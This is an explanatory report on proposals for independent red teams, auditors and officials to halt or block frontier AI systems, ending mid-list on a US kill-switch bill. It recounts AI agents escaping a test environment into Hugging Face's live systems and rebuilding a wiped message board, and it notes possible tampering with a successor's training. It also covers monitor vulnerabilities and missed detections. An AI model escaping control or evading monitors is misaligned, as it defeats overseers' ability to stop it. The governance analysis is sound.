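# Independent red teams with the power to halt AI systems: proposals, credibility and capture

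## What it means to give an outside red team the power to halt

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves when to release a system and when to shut one down. They often invite outsiders to test a system before release, but the outsiders only report what they find. Several proposals would let an outside team block a release or halt a system that is already running, and would require the company to comply.

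The question behind these proposals is who outside an AI company can say no to it and expect it to obey. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They wrote in October 2026. That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) had broken out of a test environment at OpenAI and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the executives pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. However, an evaluator can examine a company closely without having any power over what it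 does next.

### Red-teaming, evaluation and audit

A red team is a group of people who deliberately attack or provoke a system to find out how it fails. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks red-teaming the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities.

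Evaluation is a broader term than red teaming. Researchers give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to learn what it can do or whether it misbehaves. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams assessed GPT-5's ability to plan laboratory work and mount cyberattacks, among other things.

An auditor checks a company's own claims, records and procedures against the evidence for them. In November 2026, for example, METR reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its August risk report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists such reviews of a developer's own risk assessment separately from evaluations of models.

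Red teaming, evaluations and audits each give a different reason to halt. A red team that breaks through a system's safeguards has demonstrated a failure, but an unsuccessful attempt doesn't prove that there are none. An evaluation produces a measurement to compare with a limit. An audit may reveal that a safeguard the company relies on does not work or does not exist. An outside evaluator is anyone who does such work on a company without belonging to it, so an outside red team is one kind. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access close to an employee's.

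### From looking to stopping

Outsiders' power over a company can range from only looking at a system to withdrawing the company's permission to run it.

| Step | What the outsider can do | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Look | Test the system or read internal documents | Whether anyone else hears of the result, and what to do about it |
| Warn privately | Tell managers or the board about a danger | Whether to act on the warning |
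| Publish | Tell the public, customers and officials | Whether to act, now under pressure |
| Delay | Make the company wait for a set period or until a review ends | What to do once the wait is over |
| Block a release | Withhold an approval that the company needs before release | How to use the system internally, unless the block covers that too |
| Stop a running system | Order the company to halt or restrict it | What to do with its other systems, and whether to appeal |
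| Revoke permission | Withdraw a licence to train or run systems | Whether to apply for a new one |

Outside evaluators at AI companies today examine systems, warn the company privately and publish their findings. There is often a waiting period between the warning and publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix what assessors found before they published it. Evaluators' right to publish can be strong. For example, METR's agreements for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave the participating companies no right to approve the industry-wide text.

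Publishing findings can embarrass a company or alarm legislators, but the company still decides whether to halt. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR's November review found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and conceded that the company had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder for others to check. Anthropic could still decide for itself whether to slow down, although the findings prompted calls for new regulation, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) recounts.

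The terms that Anthropic announced in October 2026 and OpenAI announced in November give embedded evaluators access and publication rights. As of early December 2026, neither company's terms were known to give them the power to halt AI systems.

Stop authority, which some writers call kill-switch authority, is the right to issue an order to halt that the company must obey until someone lifts it. Its strength depends on who else may override the order, that is, lift or ignore it. If the chief executive can do so the same afternoon, the outsider's order is in effect a warning. If only a court or an independent board can, the company has to make its case to someone who does not work for it.

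An outsider who cannot halt an AI system may also turn to someone who can. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Such a lawsuit leaves the decision to a judge, who usually makes it long after the event.

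### The release gate and the emergency stop

A release gate is a point before training, internal use or release that the company needs someone's approval to pass. An emergency stop is an order to halt or restrict a system that is already running. They differ most in what happens when nobody acts. At a gate, the company cannot proceed until it gets approval, so it has a strong reason to supply the evidence needed. Under an emergency stop, the system keeps running unless the overseer notices the danger, decides that it is serious and acts in time.

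The consequences of a mistake also differ. Keeping a gate closed without good reason delays a product, while an unjustified emergency stop may cut off businesses and hospitals in the middle of their work. Sensible rules might therefore require less evidence to keep a gate closed than to interrupt a service people already depend on, although an emergency also leaves less time to gather evidence.

A gate at public release may come too late. Until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before it went on sale. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has argued against relying on this. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development and that tests of a final version could not have caught it. A model used only by the company's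 own staff might also work against its makers by tampering with the training of its successor. To give outsiders a say over these earlier stages, a gate has to come before large training runs or before the company starts using a new model internally.

The same incident shows why an emergency stop is difficult. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a report by a UN scientific panel, recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had been using and wiped the message board on which they had been communicating, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. A halt achieves very little if it ends before anyone has dealt with the cause, so a stop order needs conditions for the restart, which makes the restart a separate checkpoint.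 Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring commitments, stresses that the company's own employees decided how quickly to resume.

### The switch and the authority to use it

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control exists when identifiable people are in a position to decide that this ability should be used. It depends on technical control, but the ability to stop a system protects nobody if no one is in a position to order its use.

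Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that a company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful AI system runs across many machines and has no single off switch. Developers therefore build layers that detect suspicious behaviour, halt the agent responsible and cut off the resources it needs. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs to act.

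Detection is a weak point. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and reliably caught only 8. People designed these attacks for the test, so the figures do not give a detection rate for ordinary use, but they show that a mechanism for halting a system quickly may go unused because the monitoring has not detected a problem.

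OpenAI's procedure, which it overhauled after the Hugging Face breach, combines a switch with the authority to use it. An AI monitor reads the reasoning an agent writes as the agent works, and alerts staff when it seems to be doing something dangerous. The responders must then pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the people who judge these alerts answer to OpenAI. An outside stop authority could use the same monitoring and pause rule, and change only who decides whether an alert is false.

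Conversely, an outsider might hold a valid right to halt a system that nobody knows how to shut down completely. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a way to combine the right with the means, using chips that run only with a valid "operating license". Whoever issued the licences could then stop a system by withholding them, without the developer's help. The think tank cautioned that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate.

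### Models that nobody can recall

A stop order works on a model that the company hosts. The company keeps the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. When ordered to stop, the company can cut off customers' access by refusing requests, canceling credentials and shutting down the servers.

Some developers publish the weights instead, and anyone with enough computing power can download them and run the model. An order can still require the developer to close the download page, end its own hosted service and hold back the next version. But the order was not addressed to the people already running copies, many of them in other countries, and the developer cannot switch those copies off. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a supervisor then has no company to sit inside, and they leave it to the developers of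 open models to work out what independent challenge would look like for them.

If a model's weights are going to be published, an outside red team's only real chance to block it is before publication. Rosenbacke and colleagues state the general rule that when nobody can reverse a decision, control exists only if someone can prevent or limit it beforehand. Theft has the same effect as publication but bypasses any approval step, so the power to halt a model later always depends on keeping its weights secure. Licensed chips might in principle allow copied models to be halted too, since the licence acts on the hardware, but only if the copies ran on such chips.

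### Credibility, capture and what a stop authority needs

A stop authority is credible when the company expects its holder to use it once the conditions for a stop are met. A company that expects this will often fix a fault or postpone a release before any order arrives, so the holder of a credible authority may have ordered few stops. Credibility also makes milder measures more effective, because a warning has little effect when the recipient knows that no order will follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat an authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". They are equally wary of counting stops, since frequent intervention can reflect either a vigilant supervisor or a company with poor controls.

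An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees, or of another party, instead of the public. The company might draft the list of triggers so that no event ever meets them, or make it known that it won't rehire a strict evaluator. Rivals and governments can also capture an overseer. A rival gains from every week a competitor is halted, and a government may want to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. In those cases the company may fully expect the overseer to act, so an authority can be both credible and captured.

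Rosenbacke and colleagues say that people need information, authority, independence and time to exercise control. Information means knowing enough about the system and the company to recognise when the conditions for a stop have been met. OpenAI's own engineers needed about two months to understand what they had seen, and an outsider normally sees less.

Independence depends on who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and who can dismiss them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who own shares in the company they examine. But Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers, which experts raised as a concern in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR has also disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and its use of AI products without paying for all the computing power, give it an incentive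 to stay on good terms with the companies.

An outside red team has the power to halt an AI system only if its order binds the company and someone can enforce that order. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic lists four things that outside evaluators need: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The list does not include the power to halt, which is consistent with a scheme meant to inform the public and leave decisions with the company.

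An evaluator who has everything else it needs can still fail for lack of time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but received four. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Four days may be enough to find a glaring fault, but an evaluator who must then approve or refuse the model will be guessing about much of the rest.

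An outside team that can halt a system also needs to be accountable for misusing that power. A mistaken or malicious order could cost a company a lot of money and deprive its customers of a service. Possible safeguards include a stated standard of evidence, written reasons, an expiry date, a quick appeal and a way to remove the person who gave the order. The drawback is that if this person risks her job or savings over a halt that turns out to be unnecessary, she will also hesitate to order necessary ones, and the company will know that she is reluctant.

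## Proposals for outside evaluators who can block or stop an AI system

Some writers would give outsiders the power to stop an AI system through a contract among AI companies, some through a statute, and some through a market of licensed private inspectors. Every design has to specify who can order a stop, what triggers it, who pays the evaluators, who can override the order, and what happens if a company disobeys. Most designs that rely on government separate the people who test a system from the officials who can halt it.

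### One auditor for several developers

By 2023 AI companies had begun testing their models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, but it was unclear what they should do if a model had such a capability. *Coordinated pausing*, which Alaga and Schuett wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, proposed an answer. When a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capabilities) fails a set of tests, its developer stops training and deploying it, and other developers pause work on similar models. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

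Companies could do this voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire a shared auditor, or obey a law. Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor particularly promising because it would do a lot of good and companies might accept it.

In this version, each developer signs a contract that lets the same outside auditor test all of the developer's frontier models. If company A's model fails, the auditor tells A, which must stop training and deploying it. The auditor also tells companies B and C, which must pause work on similar models, restrict access to any they have already released, and hold back related research. None of the three may resume until the auditor allows it.

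Alaga and Schuett don't say how dangerous a test result must be to trigger a pause, only that the threshold should be very high. They also don't say how alike two models must be to count as similar, which matters most to B and C because either could argue that its own model is different enough to carry on.

The developers commission the auditor, and the scheme has no pooled fund. A single company could not switch to a more lenient auditor without leaving the scheme, but the companies together could replace an auditor they all found too strict. Alaga and Schuett also consider letting each developer choose its own auditor, so that a failure found by any auditor would pause every developer. They warn that a company that had fallen behind might then want to trigger a pause to catch up. A leading company might also trigger pauses dishonestly to hold back its rivals, so Alaga and Schuett want transparent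 tests and protected channels for whistleblowers.

A company that refuses to pause breaks its contract. In many countries a court would struggle to force it to comply, and the company could pay damages and continue. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue and making them large enough to deter this. They also suggest terms of service that let cloud providers restrict a company's computing power during a pause. A company might evade the scheme by submitting one model for testing and releasing another. The auditor could detect this by comparing digital fingerprints of the two models' weights, although companies often update a model after release.

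Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits they expect. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But that question was about what companies should do, and fewer experts may support letting an outsider force them to do it. Alaga and Schuett eventually want a law under which a regulator decides when work resumes, on the auditor's recommendation.

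### A supervisor inside each laboratory

Rosenbacke and colleagues also start from a contract, but would embed a separate team in each company, with the power to stop any action on a short, published list. They suggest three actions: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). They do not specify the amount of computing power or the level of capability.

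A concern would go first to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The person with the power to stop the system would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them. An emergency stop would be short, and only the independent body could extend it. The laboratory could appeal quickly. The supervisor would keep a public record of who overrode a stop and why. It would also record decisions not to act, so that someone could review them.

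Rosenbacke and colleagues add a trigger based on time. Each laboratory would publish how long it took to build a new generation of its system and how long an independent team took to complete a review with a scope fixed in advance. The laboratory would also commit to finishing certain work before the next major step, such as a set of evaluations or the review of a serious incident. It would have to pause if that work was unfinished, while the two durations would serve only as a warning. The proposal addresses a gap in capability tests, since a company may pass each test and still move on before anyone has understood the problems in the previous model.

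All participating laboratories would pay into a pooled fund, which the independent body would administer. Rosenbacke and colleagues' draft terms for that body add asset owners, such as pension funds, as contributors and cap each contributor's share at 20% of the money. Members of the body would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one.

The stop authority depends on a body that can hear an escalated concern and decide whether to extend an emergency halt, but the draft terms do not create one. They describe a body of five to seven people who judge companies' public statements about who controls their systems. It does not evaluate models and has no power to stop anything. To support the stop authority, it would need technical staff and a much larger mandate.

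A company facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business, but they concede that this would bind only companies willing to be supervised and that lasting oversight requires legislation. The stops on training and release would take effect only once a set number of laboratories had joined, so that the first company to sign would not be penalised.

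For now, the authors ask companies only to publish who holds which powers, a record of important decisions, the two durations and the rule, and they present the stop authority as a later step. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in companies adopting it.

### Amodei's proposal: outsiders test and the government blocks

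In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for binding rules on frontier models. Anthropic had until then mainly supported disclosure laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test every model above a computing-power threshold for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

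The government, not the third-party testers, would have the power to block or revoke a release. It would use the testers' assessment to decide whether the risks were unacceptable. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed *Advanced AI Framework* alongside the essay. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic lists several options for the power to block but does not choose one.

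In these options a government agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

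Anthropic suggests that the agency might be allowed to act only on these grounds and never on its own assessment of the risk. Evaluators would then have considerable influence but no power to stop a system themselves. The agency could act if an evaluator found serious danger, or if the evaluator was found to have been rushed. SecureBio's shortened test of the Astra model might have qualified. But the agency could not act on its own suspicion of a significant risk if neither the company nor the evaluator had reported one and the paperwork was in order.

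The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Amodei's essay describes blocking a dangerous release, but the framework's ban mostly affects the company's next model. The rules could block a model's first release only if they required an evaluation beforehand and forbade the company to release the model without one.

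Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to sue for any remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose a temporary remedy, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic also suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators, and warns that companies may shop for the most lenient evaluator. Officials could rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and assign highly rated ones to companies at random.

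Amodei leads Anthropic, one of the companies these rules would govern. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the largest laboratories can most easily absorb the fixed costs of oversight. This partly supports the accusation, although the framework's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt small developers.

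Within days of the essay, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A government can therefore restrict a model without the system of outside evaluation that Amodei proposes. Such a system would add a published reason for the restriction and a way to challenge it.

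### An emergency order that a court must confirm

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, objects that federal officials already block releases using criteria they have not specified. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a replacement for this practice. It would apply to developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold.

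Under ARI's plan, senior federal officials in offices named by statute could order a temporary halt to training, internal use or public release. They could also demand specific safeguards or recall a model already in public use. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government asked for an extension, the order would stay in force during an expedited court review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a further fixed period. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order, and the company could appeal.

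This arrangement lets the government stop a system first and defend the decision afterwards. If an agency usually has to win a lawsuit before it can act, as in one of Anthropic's options, the system keeps running during the case. Under ARI's version, the company bears the losses from a mistaken order for at least three days. That seems reasonable for an imminent threat but could be expensive if officials used the power for ordinary disputes.

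ARI expects emergency orders to be rare because each developer's own safety rules would have to include conditions for stopping. If the parties disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt until they resolved the dispute. ARI does not say who may declare such a dispute. If a private evaluator could, it could halt a project just by disagreeing, which in practice is close to having the authority to stop it.

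At first, government examiners would do all testing and inspection. Once enough qualified private verifiers existed, each developer would also hire one for each type of risk. In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, while government examiners kept a share of the work. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from a single developer. If two examiners disagreed markedly, a further review would follow.

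These private verifiers could never issue a binding order. But all examiners would have to immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that neither existing standards nor the company's own rules addressed, and officials could base an emergency order on that report. An outside red team could therefore stop a system only by persuading a senior official to order it.

### A single international developer

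An order from one government does not bind developers in other countries. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would fund it and prohibit such work elsewhere. The proposal sets aside whether governments would agree.

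MAGIC replaces case-by-case stop orders with a general ban, but someone would still need the power to stop the consortium itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) addresses a similar problem for a project run by the US government. Under the proposal, Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model, and both technical staff and leaders could start an emergency pause.

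### Private regulators with a government licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets," in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the legal think tank Institute for Law & AI, describes the reasoning behind the proposal. Legislators understand frontier systems less well than the companies do, and fixed rules soon go out of date. Private specialists could follow the technology more closely, and competition would encourage them to improve their methods.

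Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued for a similar arrangement, which he likens to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom has turned his version into model legislation. The private bodies in such schemes are usually called independent verification organisations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that influential people in American AI policy have begun to converge on the idea. Fathom promotes the model, so its account is not neutral, but the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, does include such bodies. One argument for the bill, made in Fortune (2026), is that it would make verification a separate field with its own experts, as happened with inspection and auditing in other industries.

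The amount of power these bodies would have varies greatly. In the version Alaga and Schuett describe, a licensed auditor could order a developer to pause, oversee the investigation and approve the restart. LawAI reports that under the FRONTIER Act the verifiers would audit companies and report to federal overseers. In a Connecticut pilot scheme, a certificate would help a company defend itself in court. Refusing a certificate stops a release only if the law requires one for release. Otherwise the company can still release the system but loses a legal advantage.

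LawAI mainly objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. A strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one, so competition could lower standards instead of raising them. This conflict of interest is especially serious for a verifier that can order a halt, because one order might cost its client far more than the verifier earns in fees.

Several of the proposals try to remove this incentive. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. But a company that still chooses its evaluator can pick a lenient one, whoever pays. Assigning evaluators at random or through the government addresses that problem, so pooled funding and assignment work best together. It also matters who runs the fund, because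 an industry body would leave the companies with influence over their evaluators' budget. ARI would have the regulator run it.

### Insurance instead of a licensed referee

LawAI proposes instead that developers be required to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money, so it has a financial reason to examine a developer carefully. In another article, LawAI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them. A company that insures the whole neighbourhood gains from every fire it prevents, so it may pay for precautions that no single homeowner would.

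Trout (2024) proposes a version for disasters. Developers would pay a fee, priced according to risk, for each training run above a set threshold. The threshold and the fee would depend on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in how efficiently developers use it. The government would insure losses too large for the private market.

Insurers can block the release of an AI system if the law forbids uninsured releases and insurers are free to refuse cover. A fee only makes a risky training run more expensive, so a rich company could pay it and proceed. A fee also provides no quick way to stop a running system, and insurance provides one only if the policy lets the insurer cancel cover immediately and the law then requires a shutdown.

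Insurers, however, may not know enough to judge the risk. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers cannot see which models their clients run, how the clients manage them, or whether the safeguards they claim to have exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed a way to verify their clients' precautions. CSIS is mainly concerned with businesses that use AI. An insurer with only a few large developers as clients could inspect each one more closely, but it would have almost no past disasters from which to calculate a price.

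Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US authorities for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If cover were mandatory and insurers refused to sell it, the requirement would act as a ban, even though nobody had decided to impose one. If the government provided cover instead, taxpayers would bear part of the risk and insurers would have less reason to be strict.

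Insurance therefore seems to need outside evaluators more than it replaces them. An insurer could hire a red team and refuse cover if the results were bad. The red team would then work for a company that loses money when the team misses a danger, which gives it a better incentive than working for the developer would. But insurers care about losses they would have to pay for, and may neglect harms that exceed the policy limit or that no court would attribute to the developer.

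### The case against an outside stop

Some people in the industry think outsiders should not be able to stop AI systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, for the view that companies should get the engineering right internally instead of slowing down, while independent evaluators ask them the right questions, much as financial auditors do. Engineers inside a company know its systems best, and an outsider with less information may halt something safe or demand the wrong repair. Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI models, so a slowdown would hurt its business, but this argument doesn't depend on that.

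Amodei held a related view until recently. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, binding legislation risked imposing pointless requirements and missing the real dangers, because nobody knew what form they would take. He now considers the risks clear enough to regulate the models themselves. For medicine, he still worries more about delay. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants faster approval for treatments that AI helps to discover. A critic could use the same reasoning against letting evaluators block AI models, since delaying a model also delays any treatments it would have helped to find.

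A pause that turns out to be unnecessary may also lead people to ignore the next warning, which Alaga and Schuett compare to the story of the boy who cried wolf. Companies might use a pause to improve their methods on small models and then make a sudden leap once they could train large ones again, so Alaga and Schuett want the pause to restrict research into new capabilities as well as deployment.

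Supporters of outside checks answer that these checks can also save time. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly because they can't show who checked a system or who could have stopped it, and that a company that could show both would sell more. They admit that this happens only if customers ask, and they offer no figures showing that the extra sales would make up for the delays.

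Rivals are a harder problem, because a company that stops while others continue may lose its position without making anyone safer. Alaga and Schuett considered whether a pause in the United States would let Chinese companies catch up, and judged the worry overblown. They expected pauses to be short, export controls to limit China's supply of advanced chips, and Chinese companies to have less incentive to build frontier language models. They wrote this in 2023, and the last point especially reflects the industry at that time. An agreement that takes effect only when enough companies have signed protects members from losing ground to one another, but not to a capable developer who stays outside.

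Giving outsiders the power to stop an AI system might also weaken the developer's sense of responsibility. Trout argues that developers alone should be liable for AI disasters, even without proof of fault, largely because they can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. On this view, a developer should not be able to excuse itself by saying that an outsider approved its model. Anthropic and ARI respond that complying with the rules should not give a company immunity from lawsuits. But some private verification schemes offer legal protection to developers that obtain a certificate, and the objection applies directly to those schemes.

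### Whether evaluators want the power

There is little published evidence that evaluators want to issue stop orders themselves. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of AI companies. His definition of such an audit in *The Launch of AVERI* includes checking a developer's claims about safety and security and comparing its systems and practices with relevant standards, but not ordering the developer to halt.

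Brundage expects customers and insurers to put pressure on AI developers. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he suggests that large businesses might demand an audit before buying a model, and that insurers might require one before providing cover. These businesses and insurers, rather than the auditor, would then refuse to deal with an unsafe developer.

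Alaga and Schuett thought that only ARC Evals could have served as the shared auditor in 2023. ARC Evals has since become METR, which has no known power to halt an AI system. This reflects what the companies have offered, and doesn't show whether METR would accept such power.

An evaluator might have good reasons to decline the power to stop an AI system. It would risk lawsuits over mistaken stops and blame for disasters it failed to prevent, and employees might speak less freely to someone who could shut down their project. ARI would give private verifiers some protection from liability at first but reduce it as the public came to depend on their examinations. A stop authority would need at least that much legal protection for decisions made in good faith, and enough staff to make those decisions. Otherwise the most capable evaluators may prefer to publish their findings and let someone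 else order the stop.

The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Who holds the stop | What triggers it | Who pays | Who can override it | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared auditor (Alaga and Schuett) | The auditor, by contract | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | The developers that commission the auditor | The design names no one | It owes damages or penalties, and cloud providers might restrict its computing power |
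| Supervisor inside the company (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | A person who does not report to the chief executive | Large training runs, highly capable releases, agents outside a sandbox, or an unfinished review | A pooled fund | People named in advance, who must give public reasons; the company can also appeal | It may lose investors, insurance, computing power or customers |
| Outside testing with a government block (Amodei and Anthropic) | The government, perhaps only through a court | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Possibly the government or a pooled fund | A court | Fines and a ban on further releases |
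| Emergency order (ARI) | Senior federal officials | Present or imminent severe harm | The government for its own examiners; developers, through a regulator's fund, for private ones | A court; the order lapses after 72 hours unless officials go to court | Penalties set by statute |
| International consortium (MAGIC) | Member states, through a general ban | Any advanced AI development outside the consortium | Member states | The proposal relies on agreement among members | Member states enforce the ban |
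| Regulatory market (Hadfield) | A licensed private regulator in the strongest version, otherwise the government | Failure to meet outcomes set by the government | Usually the developer | The government supervises the private regulator | Legal penalties if oversight is mandatory, otherwise the loss of a certificate |
| Mandatory insurance (LawAI and Trout) | No one directly, though an insurer may refuse cover | A risk the insurer will not accept, or a price the developer will not pay | The developer, through premiums or fees | Another insurer, or the government as last resort | It breaks the law by operating without cover |

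## Legal powers and the legitimacy of a private stop order

The main laws and bills that would let someone halt a frontier model give that power to public officials. Outside experts may examine the model, and one US bill would require them to warn of dangers, but an official decides how to respond. In the United States, this is partly because courts have found constitutional limits on the public powers that Congress can give to private bodies. A company may still agree by contract to obey a private evaluator. This avoids the constitutional problem but raises competition law issues if several rivals sign the same agreement.

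### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

The EU's AI Act is already law. Article 92 allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when the company's documents do not show whether it complies, or when the office needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending a formal alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts who are independent of AI providers to evaluate the model on its behalf, and it may require access to the model, including its source code.

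Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". These are formally "requests", but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose these fines from 2 August 2026.

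A red team appointed by the Commission could therefore supply the evidence for a recall, but the Commission would decide whether to demand one. Article 93 mainly covers models on the market, so it gives the Commission less power over models that a company is still training or uses only internally. Apollo Research sees much of the danger in those models.

The British Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment in May 2026 that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* reports that the cybersecurity bill it would amend was still going through Parliament in July.

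### A US shutdown order that waits for an incident

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to stop AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers AI systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

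These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. But the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, meaning one of the following:

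- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its makers did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
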